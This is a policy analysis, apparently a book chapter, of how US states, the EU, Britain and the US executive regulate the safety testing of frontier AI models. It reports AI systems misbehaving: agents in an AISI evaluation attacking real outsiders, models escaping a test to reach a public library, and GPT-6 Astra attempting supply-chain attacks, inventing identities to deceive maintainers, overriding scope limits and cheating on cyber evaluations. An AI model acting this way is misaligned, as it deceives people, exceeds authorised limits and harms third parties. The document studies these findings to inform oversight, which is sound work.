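A company can obey all three laws by honestly describing poor testing. Suppose developer A tries 50 prompts about biological weapons, gets no dangerous replies and reports that it found nothing. Developer B hires biologists, gives the model software tools, tries 10,000 prompts and reports 40 dangerous replies. A's model will look safer in the summaries, although A ran too few prompts to show that it is. Even if A's prompts were as good as B's, A can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 6 per cent,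 while B has measured a rate of 0.4 per cent.

B has also taken on more legal risk, because it breaks the law if it cuts short the exercise its framework promised. As with voluntary promises, this gives a careful company a reason to promise less.

Defenders of reporting laws reply that publishing the details of a weak test exposes it to criticism. If a company has to publish the number of prompts it used, a journalist, a rival or a business customer can see how thin the test was, and a legislator can use it as evidence for a stricter law. Biden's order could not work this way, since only the government saw the results. The argument is good, but it depends on how much detail companies have to publish. SB 53 requires summaries and results but does not specify that companies must report the number of attempts, the testers' skills or whether the safety filters were on. Developers may also redact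 trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety or national security, as long as they describe in general terms what they removed and why. Some of the most useful facts about a weapons test will fall under that exception.

An early dispute partly supports both sides. In February 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had noticed the missing commitments on Anthropic's website, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for the model's level of cyber risk. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording had been ambiguous, and that it required those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. A small group of outsiders could make the accusation only because the framework and the model's safety report were both public. But OpenAI had written the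 rule it was accused of breaking, and could also say what it had meant. Only the attorney general can take such a case to court.

The laws probably do most to keep companies' reporting from getting worse. A developer that now publishes a long system card can't quietly stop, and the laws also require reports from developers that have never published anything. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public weeks before publishing its safety information, which would raise a clearer legal question today. SB 53 requires the report by the time a developer makes a model available to others, except when access is given mainly to develop or evaluate it. To use that exception, Google would have to argue that millions of ordinary users had access mainly for those purposes.

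### Colorado's reward for red teaming

Colorado tried to encourage testing without requiring companies to test or report on it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as jobs, loans and housing. A company accused of violating the act could defend itself by showing that it had found and fixed the problem through red teaming.

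Suppose an employer sent its hiring tool the same CVs under two sets of names, as in the earlier example, then found and fixed a gap in the tool's recommendations. If the attorney general later sued over the gap, the Colorado General Assembly's *SB205* (2024) would have required the employer to prove two things in its defense. First, it had discovered and cured the violation through red teaming or adversarial testing "as those terms are defined or used by" NIST, through an internal review, or through feedback it had encouraged. Second, it otherwise complied with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent. The CV test involves no attack, so it might have counted only as an internal review.

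A company that looks for faults creates evidence against itself, and reporting laws make this problem worse. Colorado's rule addressed this by making it safer to look than not to look, provided the company also fixed what it found. But the protection applied only to actions by the attorney general, so a rejected applicant could still sue under ordinary discrimination law. It also depended on the "latest version" of a federal framework that the Trump administration had told NIST to rewrite.

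Nobody ever used the defence. Legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026, and xAI challenged it in court. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, had confirmed he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reported that Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive" and said he had been "maybe a little bit ahead" of his time.

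The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. Companies will have to tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, let them correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review. The law drops the red-teaming defence and instead usually gives a company that breaks the rules 60 days to fix the violation after the attorney general writes to it. That is a sensible way to deal with a missing notice, but it gives companies no reason to search for bias beforehand. Discrimination remains illegal under older laws, and courts will divide liability between the developer of a tool and the company that used it according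 to their fault. The new law would not cover the bank's customer-service chatbot if the bank did not intend it for important decisions about people and its terms of use forbade that use.

### The attempt to override state laws

Trump has tried to stop states from making these rules. His Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order criticised Colorado's 2024 act, suggesting that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers.

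An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one works by indirect pressure. The Justice Department was to set up a team to sue states, and the Commerce Department was to list burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. On reporting specifically, Commerce was to look for laws that force companies to disclose information in ways that might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones. The commission regulates telephone networks and broadcasting, and it is doubtful that it has the power to do this.

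Only Congress could settle the matter quickly, and it has repeatedly declined to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding state laws for three years. One safety group thought the draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws. By 4 December, according to the newsletter Transformer, none of the three main proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the Democrats' victory in the midterms to leave the patchwork of state laws in place,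 though it could also lead to a federal standard.

Supporters of a federal override argue that a model is the same product in every state and that its developer shouldn't have to satisfy 50 legislatures. For frontier models, the burden so far looks modest. A developer that discovers a serious incident must report it to New York and Illinois within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, and it could meet all three deadlines by sending the same document to each state within 72 hours. New York rewrote its law to match California's SB 53, which lets California accept incident reports made under a federal rule that is at least as strict. The argument is stronger for laws like Colorado's, which apply to thousands of ordinary employers and lenders and could differ much more from state to state.

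New York finished its law and Illinois passed one despite the order. If Congress overrode these state laws without replacing them with a federal requirement, the public would have to rely on the White House accord, which doesn't require companies to publish anything about their tests.

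## The European Union's duty to test and to bring in outside evaluators

The American state laws let developers decide how hard to test their models but require them to report that testing honestly. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to attack their own models and document the results. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break this rule. Most of the leading developers have also signed a code of practice under which independent outsiders normally have to test a new model before it goes on sale.

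### Models above the threshold

The duty applies to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models can cause. Regulators can't observe that risk while a model is in training, so the law uses computing power as a stand-in. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is presumed to be in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order and California's SB 53. The developer in the earlier example, whose 20,000 chips needed 116 days to reach the American threshold, would pass the European one in less than 12 days.

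The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as models above the threshold. A developer can try to have a model removed from this class by using evidence of its abilities to show that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

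The threshold may be too low. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety rules assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them. In July 2025 they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and they urged the Commission to raise the threshold, add capability tests or make it easier to contest the presumption. The Commission has the power to change the threshold but has not done so yet.

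### What the law asks for and what the code adds

Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to find and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The article, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, doesn't mention outside testers, so a developer could use only its own staff. A developer can show that it complies by following an approved code of practice, meeting a European technical standard once one exists, or persuading the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means" of complying.

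Most developers have chosen the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which came out on 10 July 2025. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other developers get. Two of the code's chapters cover transparency and copyright, and the third contains the testing rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the third chapter in full.

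Signatories must always assess four risks:

- **Weapons:** the model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated attacks, for example on power or water systems.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion or deception.

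They must also look for other systemic risks, and the chapter suggests areas to consider, including discrimination, privacy, public mental health and child sexual abuse material. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced abilities, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread widely. A developer could argue that discrimination is not specific to its new model because older, weaker models discriminate too. Fraud, the bank's concern, might be excluded for the same reason. The chapter also covers models rather than the products other companies build on them, so the bank has no duties under it.

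For each risk, the developer imagines how the harm could happen, tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, and compares the result with limits it has set in advance. If the risk is too high, the developer must hold the model back or add safeguards and assess it again. The chapter suggests red teaming as one test method, alongside benchmarks and uplift studies, but it requires the developer to do some open-ended testing and to check that its safeguards withstand jailbreaks and attempts to train them away.

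The testers must also draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the likely attackers could. This closes much of the gap left by the American reporting laws. A developer that tried 50 simple prompts about biological weapons and reported finding nothing could satisfy SB 53 but would breach the code.

### When outsiders have to test

Besides running its own tests, a signatory must have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, unless one of two exemptions applies.

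Under the code, an "independent" evaluator has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and is free to reach its own conclusions. A testing firm that earned nearly all its income from one developer would presumably not qualify. The code lets the developer choose the evaluator and doesn't forbid the developer to pay it, so developers could still favor lenient firms. The developer must, however, explain its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

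Evaluators need expertise in the risk being tested, experience of testing models and secure ways of handling information. If they need to see trade secrets, they must agree to keep them confidential. The chapter offers a guide to the expertise a testing team should have: a relevant doctorate or equivalent research, experience developing a widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in the field.

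The developer must give outside evaluators "adequate" access. Where appropriate, this includes the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, its written reasoning and data about its inner workings. The chapter treats 20 business days as enough time for most tests, a week more than METR had at Anthropic in March 2026. Evaluators must also get enough computing power to run long tests and repeat them. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts or the model's replies without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass a particular test.

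The first exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The developer may use the earlier model as a reference if it went on the market before the chapter's publication, or if it has been through the full assessment and the AI Office has the report. The new model must not create a materially different way for the harm to happen. Apart from trivial differences, it must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question. The developer must also know of no other reason to think the new model is more dangerous.

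A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if no outsider ever tested it, but this apparent loophole matters less every month. A model no more capable than those of mid-2025 is far behind the best ones of late 2026, so the exemption mostly covers small, cheap models, in which tests would probably find little.

The second exemption is more open to abuse. It applies when the developer has searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, but can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The developer must then count the missing test as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations do this work, so some genuine searches will fail. But a search could also fail because the developer offered low pay or insisted on controlling what the evaluators publish, and the AI Office might not learn of this until launch day.

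### A new model, step by step

Suppose a developer trains a new flagship model with 4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. The developer notifies the Commission and finishes its safety framework at least two weeks before the launch. It then lists the four compulsory risks and considers adding discrimination, but leaves it out because its older models had the same fault.

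Next it compares the new model with its previous flagship, which has been through the full process. The old model scored 70 on a test of general ability and the new one scores 82. Because every comparison includes general ability, the higher score rules out the first exemption for all four risks, even if the new model is no better at answering questions about nerve agents.

The developer therefore advertises for evaluators. After 20 business days it has qualified teams for weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, but none for manipulation. The three teams then test for another 20 business days. The search and the tests take eight weeks, not counting time for contracts and repairs, so a developer that starts looking a month before launch won't finish in time.

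The cyber team gives the model 20 practice networks to attack. The model breaks into 12 with its safeguards off and 3 with them on. The developer's limit is 2, so it can't launch the model yet. The developer adds a monitor that blocks suspicious sessions, and in a second round the model breaks into only 1.

That result is below the limit, but 20 attempts are too few to confirm that the model's true success rate is below it. A model that succeeded 20 per cent of the time, twice the limit, would still produce one success or none in about 7 per cent of such tests. The code requires a safety margin for this kind of uncertainty. The developer chooses the size of the margin and has to justify it.

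Only the developer's own staff have tested the model for manipulation. In their tests, conversations with the model move people's opinions by 12 points on a 100-point scale, and the limit is 15. If the developer adds 2 points to account for the missing outside test, the model passes with 14, but if it adds 5, the model fails with 17. The code doesn't specify how many points to add, so a developer eager to launch has a reason to choose 2.

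By launch day, the developer must give the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The report must include all relevant test results, at least five randomly chosen examples from each evaluation, any available reports from the outside teams, and an explanation if one is missing. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may submit the full report up to 15 business days after launch, with an interim version in the meantime. The developer doesn't need the Office's approval to launch. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

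Three months later, the developer releases a smaller and cheaper version that scores lower on every test. This version can qualify for the first exemption, so no outside evaluator has to examine it.

### Access after the launch

Unless the first exemption applies, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to a model once it is on the market, including a version with the fewest safeguards. The developer publishes the criteria for choosing the evaluators, so the doctoral student who studies fraud could at least apply.

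An outside evaluator accepted by the developer would have much of the protection that Longpre and colleagues want. Signatories promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing or publishing, which rules out both lawsuits and account closures. Evaluators must avoid deliberate disruption, handle other people's data lawfully, and not use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure rules, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The promise doesn't cover people the developer turned away, and it binds only companies that signed.

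### The argument over outside testers

Before drafting began, the economists Rehse, Valet and Walter of ZEW, a German research institute, argued in *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models* (April 2024) that developers should not test alone. They pointed out that developers decided how to reward their red teamers and which results to report, which invites cherry-picking. Red teamers also often judged their own success.

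The proposal separates four roles. The developer supplies the model and pays for the exercise. An independent organiser runs it and recruits the red teamers and validators. Red teamers attack the model, and validators decide whether each reply is harmful and how serious it is. Red teamers earn more for flaws that are severe or new. For example, an organiser might pay €2,000 for a new way to obtain weapons advice, €200 for a new way to provoke an insult and €20 for another example of a known trick. Red teamers would have little reason to keep rewording an attack that already works, as hurried players did at DEF CON.

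They also want red teaming to measure how much effort it takes to make a model misbehave, since no test can rule out misbehaviour. If a tester needed €200 worth of time to break a bank's chatbot last year and needs €20,000 worth now, the bank has made progress, even though the chatbot still isn't safe against a rich attacker.

Paying outside evaluators for each flaw they find would encourage developers to fix their models before testing, because a better model would cost less to test. Rehse and colleagues compare their scheme to financial audits, in which companies also pay their auditors. The scheme's weakness is that the developer commissions the organiser, so a lenient organiser could win the work here too.

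The first draft of the code, in November 2024, would have required signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and named the AI Office as a possible tester, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. In February 2025 Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, called the code a "step in the wrong direction", and Meta's Joel Kaplan described its requirements as "unworkable". Google had asked NIST to limit external testing a year earlier.

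The final text is a compromise. It keeps outside testing as the rule and specifies access and time for evaluators, which the voluntary promises never did, but it gives developers the two exemptions and lets them choose their own evaluators. It no longer names the AI Office as a tester before release, although the Office can demand access to a model under a separate power in the Act. The code also leaves out ZEW's reward scheme and its separation of attackers from validators.

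The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) states that the March 2025 draft had also dropped the planned numerical performance indicators. The drafters tightened the reporting duties instead. Indicators might have made the developer's choice between a margin of 2 and 5 less arbitrary, though any fixed number would have quickly become outdated.

### The argument over which harms were compulsory

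The first draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. By the third draft, the drafters had moved it to a list of risks that companies only had to consider, which left the four risks that are compulsory today. Rights groups, including the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, objected that fundamental rights had become optional. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also protested that a voluntary code should not narrow what legislators had agreed.

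They had a reasonable case, because the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights, and manipulation stayed on the compulsory list even though it is at least as hard to measure as discrimination. The drafters could reply that the Act also limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the most advanced abilities, which describes help with a novel pathogen better than a biased hiring tool. The final chapter requires developers to conduct a structured search for risks to fundamental rights, but a developer can still conclude that it found none.

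The Commission offered developers dedicated workshops on the third draft, and the chairs planned extra ones for civil society groups and for firms that build on others' models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. These meetings reveal little about who had more influence, but developers could refuse to sign the code, an advantage that campaign groups lacked.

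### Who signed

The Commission lists 28 full signatories to the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms unlikely to train a model close to the threshold, and none is a Chinese developer. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the copyright rules as overreach. Meta refused to sign, and Kaplan said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

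Even though Meta refused to sign the code, if it offers a model above the threshold in Europe, it must still attack the model, document the attacks and convince the Commission that its methods are adequate. But it never promised to bring in outside evaluators, and Article 55 doesn't clearly require them. The Commission could treat the code as the benchmark for all companies and reject purely internal testing as inadequate. Meta would then have a good argument that the Commission was turning a voluntary code into law, and only the EU's courts could settle the dispute.

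### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers have had to comply since August 2025, but the Commission could not punish them for the first year. Instead, it held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which it still prefers as a first step, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can now also demand information, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

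The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million, while the maximum in California is $1 million per violation. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, the €15 million maximum would be 15 per cent of its turnover, though any fine must be proportionate. The Commission can also fine a company that gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model.

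The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Office asked how companies protect their models, allow independent external testing and monitor models after release. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it learn of tests that companies ran badly or never ran.

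After the summer's break-ins, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and raised the possibility of a recall, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. No fine or recall appears to have followed by early December.

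It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the first test of the question. The Act regulates products, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. A model that breaks into another company's systems during a pre-release test may therefore fall outside the Act. The Commission disagrees, and told Soares that developers' duties run from the start of the main training run until the model is retired.

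The Commission has a stronger position against companies that signed the code. These companies promised to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI signed, but the Commission has acknowledged that the company filed no report after its models escaped a test in May and reached RubyGems, a public library of software. A company that breaks the code doesn't automatically break the law, but it can hardly use the code as proof of compliance.

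Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators enforce these commitments and perhaps require developers to restrict internet access until they fix a problem. He considers restricting a model's sale one of the strongest tools in the Act, but points out that a company can say it has already fixed the problem, or has shut down the model and moved to another. This makes a sales restriction less effective against agents in a laboratory, though it would still hurt a company earning money from the same model in Europe.

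The EU's simplification package, the Digital Omnibus, has left this part of the Act almost untouched. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as some hiring tools, until December 2027, or August 2028 if they are built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. The delay doesn't directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted while the package was still under negotiation. The Commission's current text of Article 51 marks changes made by the package, and there are none. The developer of a general-purpose model therefore gets no extra time, even when the model is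 part of a hiring tool whose own deadline was postponed.

Political pressure may slow enforcement more than legal limits do. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Before the new powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups wrote to the Commission urging it to use them "with confidence and resolve" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, wanted that message on record before the first decisions because she thinks the first three to six months are likely to shape enforcement for years. By October, even Axel Voss, a German conservative allied with the Commission's president, complained that enforcement was not at the level he wanted (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter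 #112*).

The AI Office is also short of people. In July it had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. If the safety team had to follow 15 developers, it would have about two and a half people for each. They would have to read reports hundreds of pages long and might also have to test the models themselves. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. The chairs of the code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone, with higher pay and faster hiring. They pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no such rules to enforce but has recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

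## Governments that test models themselves

The European Commission can demand a model for testing but has few people to test it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the specialists, but no law requires developers to give it access to their models or act on its findings. The American testing centre, CAISI, also relies on agreements with companies. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a second American scheme, in which the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have dangerous hacking capabilities.

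### From early access to a private report

A government test usually begins with an agreement in which a developer offers early access to a model and the government promises to protect the developer's secrets. Shortly before launch, the developer gives officials a nearly finished version, often with some safeguards switched off. The officials test it for days or weeks and report privately to the developer, which can then fix the model, add safeguards, delay the launch or go ahead as planned. The officials may publish some results later, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

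Government testing before a launch can be very quick. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI tested a pre-release version of the OpenAI model from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI launched the model within about a week and said that it met the company's own "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. AISI could not have stopped the launch, and it published its results on 1 December, about two weeks after customers began using the model.

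These tests could show the bank what its attackers may soon be able to do, but they would not reveal flaws in the bank's chatbot.

### The British and American institutes

The AI Security Institute (AISI) studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists its agreements and publications. In April 2024, AISI agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. Later that year, the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. AISI has since signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind and begun a partnership with Microsoft. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

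AISI publishes much more than most government bodies that handle secrets. It gives away its testing software, Inspect, and reports on faults in its own methods. In July 2026, for example, it disclosed that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. It has also found that models score higher when given more computing power, so an institute on a tight budget may underestimate what a model can do.

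The American centre has made less of its work public. NIST signed agreements that gave it access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

The two institutes still work together. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. They did not need the developer's permission, but they could test the model only after its public release.

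### September 2026: attacks on simulated outsiders

Government testers can lose control of a model, as companies can. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents that AISI was running took sustained, unapproved action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people install).

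Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI built a simulated environment to test whether the model would do the same. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model received a hard hacking exercise, a list of permitted targets and, in most scenarios, notes on earlier failed attempts. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, but other language models simulated the websites, the computer systems and the people who maintain public software. AISI ran each of 100 scenarios five times, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off.

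In 29 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra reached the most serious stage, trying to deliver malicious code to an outside software project. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, in none. GPT-6 Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive the people in charge of the software, or used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Many runs ended with the model still stuck at an earlier stage, so longer tests might have produced higher rates.

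In the ten scenarios that most often provoked attacks, AISI made the instructions clearer by adding the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Runs with attacks on outsiders fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. This supports Anthropic's decision to phrase limits as direct instructions, but a model that disobeys a plain limit in 8 per cent of difficult cases still needs other controls.

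The model also asked for permission in 82 per cent of runs in those ten scenarios. It always received the same automatic reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs it treated that reply as consent. A company that runs agents overnight with a similar automatic reply could be approving actions that nobody has considered.

As in Anthropic's own tests, the model may have recognised the simulation, and Souly and colleagues think this could explain some of the attacks. The comparison with older models could also be distorted if they were worse at recognising the simulation. OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. The results therefore don't predict how often customers will see such attacks, but they are a good reason to keep the model in a sealed environment when it practises hacking.

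### December 2026: the hardest practice network

AISI's next published test of these models measured whether they could break into a well-defended company. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's earlier practice networks had contained a deliberate weakness for models to find. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete one of them, which simulated a small, poorly defended company. Zero Energy had stronger security and no deliberate weakness, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

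Both GPT-6 models broke in every time they completed a run:

| Model | Simulated runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code to outsiders, September | Zero Energy runs solved, December | Median time to solve Zero Energy | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0%, on fewer scenarios | Not tested | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29% | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
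| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not tested | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts on this network. The sample is small, but a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would do this only about 5 per cent of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate was probably higher. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier practice networks.

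The test conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real company might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack. The test is strong evidence that the model can find its own way through a well-defended network, but much weaker evidence that a criminal with an ordinary account could do the same to a real company.

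AISI had hoped to use the Zero Energy test for longer, but AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" the tests the first time. A test that every new model passes can no longer show which is more dangerous, and Zero Energy reached that point in less time than it took to build. The published result was still useful to defenders. The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience at once, and that advice is more persuasive when they can see the evidence behind it.

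### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The American scheme set up in June 2026 deals with this kind of danger but keeps the test secret. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its third section, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to set up the following process with other officials:

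1. The agencies develop a classified way to measure how good AI models are at cyberattacks and other advanced cyber work.
2. The director of the NSA consults other officials and determines when a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building belongs in that class.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
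5. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may come well before the public launch. If a developer planned to release a covered model to its partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April, the government could start testing on 30 January. If the bank in the earlier example were a trusted partner, it could spend March using the model to find security flaws in its own software, before fraudsters had access to the same tool. A rival bank that wasn't chosen couldn't start until April. The order doesn't specify how long the partner stage lasts or how to choose between the two banks.

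It also leaves open what should happen after a bad result. Officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so developers might not learn everything the officials found. No provision requires developers to fix the model.

Participation is legally voluntary. The order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, permit or "preclearance" for developing or releasing a model. But the clause applies only to that section and does not limit the government's other powers. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. Companies aware of this may not feel free to decline. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

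The order also shifts influence from civilian testers to an intelligence agency. The NSA director makes the determination, while NIST is only consulted, through the commerce secretary. The order doesn't mention CAISI. Giving the NSA this role makes some sense for hacking, since it knows more about the subject than almost anyone. But the agency may also want to use the abilities it finds, which would give it a reason to want models finished as well as safe. Three days after signing the order, Trump told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

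### Ninety days, fourteen or thirty

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but rejected it a few hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. According to BGR, a lobbying firm that compared the two texts, the May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to trusted partners, while the signed order allows up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

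The longest window, 90 days, would have put developers at a commercial disadvantage. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after AISI reported on GPT-6 Astra, so a 90-day review could have lasted longer than a model remained the company's best. A rival that stayed out of the voluntary scheme could also have launched first.

Fourteen days include only about ten working days, half of what the EU's code of practice treats as enough for most tests. AISI needed four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, but it had prepared the network in advance. If officials found something unexpected, they would need time to design a new test, and the developer would need time to make a fix that officials could check. Thirty days, or about 21 working days, is probably enough for one thorough round of tests but leaves little time for a second.

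Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the technology industry. He thought Sacks may have won the dispute over the delay but lost the larger one. He considered the rest of the order largely the same as the draft, and thought companies still feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory.

### A finished framework that stays private

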